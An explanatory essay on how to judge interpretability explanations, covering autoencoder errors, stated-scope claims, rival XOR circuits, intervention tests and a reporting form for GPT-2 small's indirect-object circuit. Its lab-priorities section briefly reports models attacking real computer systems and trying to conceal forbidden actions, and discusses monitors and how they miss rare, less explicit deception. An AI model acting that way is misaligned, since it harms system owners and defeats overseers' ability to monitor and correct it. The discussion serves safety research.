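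Google DeepMind reached its position partly through its own research on sparse autoencoders. In 2024, the team developed autoencoders with smaller errors but couldn't tell how much the improvement mattered or how small the error needed to be. The team got clearer answers from practical tasks. It expected a classifier that used only a few autoencoder features to stay accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, but it mostly didn't. Autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. The team now thinks that even attempts at full reverse-engineering should be judged by results on tasks rather than by the size of the error.

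Critics worry that this rewards the wrong work. According to *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, interpretability methods that have to compete with simpler techniques survive because they perform better on a task, not because they lead to understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from modest, practical steps.

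Google DeepMind has a better answer to the first criticism, arguing that a task can itself test understanding. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether a second team can find it without being told. Or they can use an explanation to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from behaving deceptively. Explanations do well on these tests when they are right about something new.

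Testing whether an explanation is useful for a purpose doesn't remove the problem of unexplained behavior, because the test may be easier than the real use. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly decides to lie. It could get a perfect score on a test made up of such cases and miss every lie that the model plans less openly. Researchers can therefore measure an explanation's usefulness only on a substitute for the real use. When the purpose is assurance, the substitute has to include rare and deliberately difficult cases, which makes this standard nearly as demanding as requiring a near-total explanation.

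### Claims limited to what was tested

A researcher can also narrow the claim without changing the explanation. By this standard, an explanation can leave any amount of behavior unexplained if the claim clearly excludes that behavior. For example, an explanation of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names in 15 sentence templates doesn't become false because the model does something else in a sixteenth.

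The most detailed version, *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* on the Mechanistic Validity website, distinguishes three levels of claim. An implementational claim identifies the components that matter, an algorithmic claim describes the procedure they carry out, and a computational claim describes the problem the model is solving. Evidence for one level is not automatically evidence for the next. For example, ablating a head can show that it matters, but calling it a Name Mover Head also implies something about what it does.

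The website rates the evidence for the indirect-object circuit as strong on which heads are involved, moderate on the procedure they carry out, and weak on the problem they solve. The evidence on the procedure is moderate because a different procedure might fit the same results. The evidence on the problem is weak because naming the indirect object may be one case of a more general ability to work out who a sentence refers to.

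To make the scope of a claim explicit, *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* recommends that researchers:

- name the level of each claim before collecting evidence
- describe the result as "a circuit" found by a particular procedure, unless a second procedure supports calling it "the circuit"
- check afterwards that no sentence makes a claim at a higher level than its evidence
- report the share of tested cases in which the claim holds
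- test another family of models, or limit the claim to the one tested

The fourth recommendation uses a coverage ratio:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{tested cases in which the claim holds}}{\text{all tested cases}}$$

The website's example is copy suppression in head L10H7, for which it gives a coverage of 76.9%. McDougall and colleagues calculated that figure as a reduction in average KL divergence, so it could come from a good match on every token or from a perfect match on some and a poor match on others. The website describes the other 23% as cases that nobody has characterized, but the figure is not a share of cases.

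When the output is a number, counting the cases a circuit explains also requires a tolerance. Suppose a model's logit difference is 4 on each of two prompts, and a circuit gives 6 and 2. Coverage is 100% if the circuit may be off by up to 50%, but zero if it may be off by only 25%. The coverage figure means little unless the researcher chose the tolerance in advance and reports it.

One objection to the stated-scope standard is that it makes success too easy. A researcher could find the prompts on which a circuit works, define the scope as those prompts, and report 100% coverage. To prevent this, researchers should define the scope by something they can know before running the circuit, such as the sentence template. The scope could then be "sentences with two names, each in one of these 15 templates", but not "sentences on which the circuit agrees with the model".

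A deeper objection is that a claim about tested prompts can't by itself serve the purpose of this research. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that an influential early paper hoped interpretability would help people anticipate problems nobody had yet observed, including in future models. A careful defender of stated scope would agree, since the standard determines whether a claim is honest, not whether it is useful. An honest label on a narrow explanation at least warns people not to rely on it for anything wider.

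### Perfect fits that disagree

These standards concern how much an explanation misses, but an explanation that misses nothing can still be wrong. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One of them has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

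Researchers ran every possible circuit within a network by itself and kept the 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose output matched the neuron's activity. They found 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

The second method started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried two ways to compute XOR:

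- Check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true.
- Check whether only the first input is true, check whether only the second is, and see if either check succeeds.

Researchers matched the intermediate steps of two algorithms to groups of neurons in a network, then swapped signals between runs to see whether the network responded as each algorithm predicted. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. The researchers found 159 matches with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm, so by this test the network carries out both algorithms in many different places.

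Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to about 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

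Some of these explanations may differ only slightly. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, so circuits that differ by a single connection could count separately. XOR is also an unusually weak test, since a circuit has to give the right answer for only four combinations of inputs. A language task would rule out far more candidates, though a language model also has far more components that could form them. Nobody can count the circuits in a large model, so the results don't show how many rival explanations the indirect-object circuit has.

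Choosing the simplest explanation helps, but Méloux and colleagues found that it could not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one additional neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of a completely different one.

Another problem is that researchers can choose how an algorithm's steps correspond to a network's signals. According to *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that if the correspondence can be any nonlinear function, interchange intervention accuracy is nearly perfect even for networks with random, untrained weights. An untrained network hasn't learned the algorithm, so high accuracy under such a correspondence isn't evidence that a network uses the algorithm.

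A flexible enough mapping can make an explanation fit even an untrained network. The network's signals still differ from prompt to prompt, so the mapping can extract the names from them, compute the answer itself, and insert whatever signal makes the network produce that answer. Restricting the mapping to simple linear functions makes this much harder, but researchers could then miss variables that the network represents in a more complicated way. Whatever the restriction, they can apply the same method to an untrained copy of the network. If the explanation fits equally well there, a perfect score on the trained network is not evidence of what training produced.

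Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of explanatory faithfulness, an explanation must match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. Each step should correspond to a place in the network, and the whole explanation should be precise enough to run as a program.

The results on perfect fits show that whether an explanation matches a network depends on which mappings between them are allowed. Each of the 159 XOR explanations matches the network's signals under some mapping, and a network with random weights can match almost anything if the mapping is unrestricted. Explanatory faithfulness is a sensible goal, but researchers can use it as a standard only if they limit the mappings they allow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the field depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms networks learn in order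 to generalize. If the conjecture is false for some behavior, even a perfectly faithful explanation of that behavior would be useless to a human reader.

New interventions can help researchers choose between explanations that have fit equally well so far. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from neuroscience. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neural activity in the front of both halves of its brain predicts the movement. Each half might maintain this activity by itself, or the halves might depend on each other. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover in time for the movement. This suggests that either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

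Recording the normal activity more accurately would not have revealed this, and the same is true of a circuit. If two explanations both reproduce the model's outputs, researchers need to find an intervention for which the explanations imply different results, such as which later signals should change and which should stay the same. Hu and colleagues recommend stating those predictions explicitly, because many accounts of what a component does are compatible with the fact that ablating it has an effect.

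Some people think an explanation need not be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Similarly, if two explanations of a network predict the same result for every possible change to it, either can be used to predict its behavior or edit it. The XOR explanations have not passed such a broad test, so they may still give different predictions for changes that matter.

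### How laboratories changed their aims

The two laboratories behind much of this research have both moved away from trying to explain everything. Google DeepMind says it has turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems whose solutions would make advanced AI safer. Its reasons for disappointment with the earlier goal include self-repair, which makes ablation results hard to interpret, and autoencoder errors that show no sign of disappearing. It argues that researchers can do useful work without full reverse-engineering, but doesn't claim that full reverse-engineering is impossible.

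Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing how models think without explaining individual components.

One reason for the change is that developers may be losing an easier way to monitor models. Language models often write out their reasoning before answering, and people can read it for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which its models have attacked real computer systems or tried to conceal forbidden actions.

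Some newer tools give up mechanistic detail for breadth. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text, a method it calls natural language autoencoders. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that one can't trace which part of the activity led to which part of the text, and that the text may describe thoughts the model never had. Lindsey writes that concern about models' unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal signals directly.

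Using partial explanations for monitoring means judging them by whether they are good enough for that purpose, and monitoring tolerates few gaps. A monitor is most valuable when it catches rare misbehavior, but a good average score is least reassuring about rare cases. The laboratories' decisions are evidence that full explanations are hard to get and that partial ones are useful, but not that what partial explanations leave out is harmless.

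Other researchers have recently become more optimistic about understanding networks in detail. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news article, describes an argument by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire that neurons are quite orderly and researchers have been misreading them. In an early image-recognition network, for example, one neuron that responded to both cars and cats turned out to respond to a V shape they share. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the argument little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

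According to testingthewaters, Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of language model raises the loss by 2.9%. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, that rise is equivalent to training with about 44% less compute, so the weak activations matter more than the 2.9% suggests. The result also shows that a small share of the activations accounts for most of the model's performance, but it doesn't explain what those activations do.

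### A reporting form for the indirect-object circuit

The standards require different information, and a single faithfulness score provides little of it. The form below combines the recommendations in *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* with other measurements relevant to the behavior the circuit leaves unexplained. "Unmeasured" means the studies named in the form report no value.

| Item | Entry |
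|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small, one published set of weights |
| Target behavior | Preference for the indirect object's name over the subject's, by logit difference, in sentences from 15 templates |
| Explanation | 26 of 144 attention heads, in seven classes, carrying out a three-step procedure |
| Parts left running but not explained | All MLPs |
| Ablation for the main score | Other heads replaced with averages over prompts that contain three different names |
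| Main score | 87% of the average logit difference (3.10 of 3.56) |
| Margin of error for the main score | Unmeasured |
| Score under other ablations | Median well over 100% when Miller and colleagues ablated connections at specified token positions; lower with values from other prompts |
| Coverage: share of prompts within a stated tolerance | Unmeasured |
| Agreement with the model's answer | 99.5% where the model is right, 15.2% where it is wrong (Zhang and colleagues) |
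| Match to all next-token probabilities | Average KL divergence of 5.15 and a largest value of 14.64, with replacement prompts that also changed objects and places (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso) |
| Largest mismatch after removing the same heads from circuit and model | 3.09, found by a greedy search |
| Noise ceiling | 100%, with fixed arithmetic |
| Residue due to randomness | None |
| Residue due to the test | Present, since the score changes with the ablation; share unmeasured |
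| Residue due to missing mechanism | Present, since restoring 63 pairings of a head with a position reproduces most of the model's errors; share of the 13% unmeasured |
| Residue due to incompressible detail | Unmeasured |
| Circuits found by a second procedure | Substantial overlap, according to *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*; no figure given |
| Number of rival circuits that fit equally well | Unmeasured |
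| Retrained copies of GPT-2 small | Unmeasured |
| Strength of evidence by level of claim | Components strong, procedure moderate, problem being solved weak (*The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*) |
| Claim that the evidence supports | In GPT-2 small, on these templates, a circuit of 26 heads reproduces most of the average preference for the right name when the MLPs run normally and averages replace the other heads |
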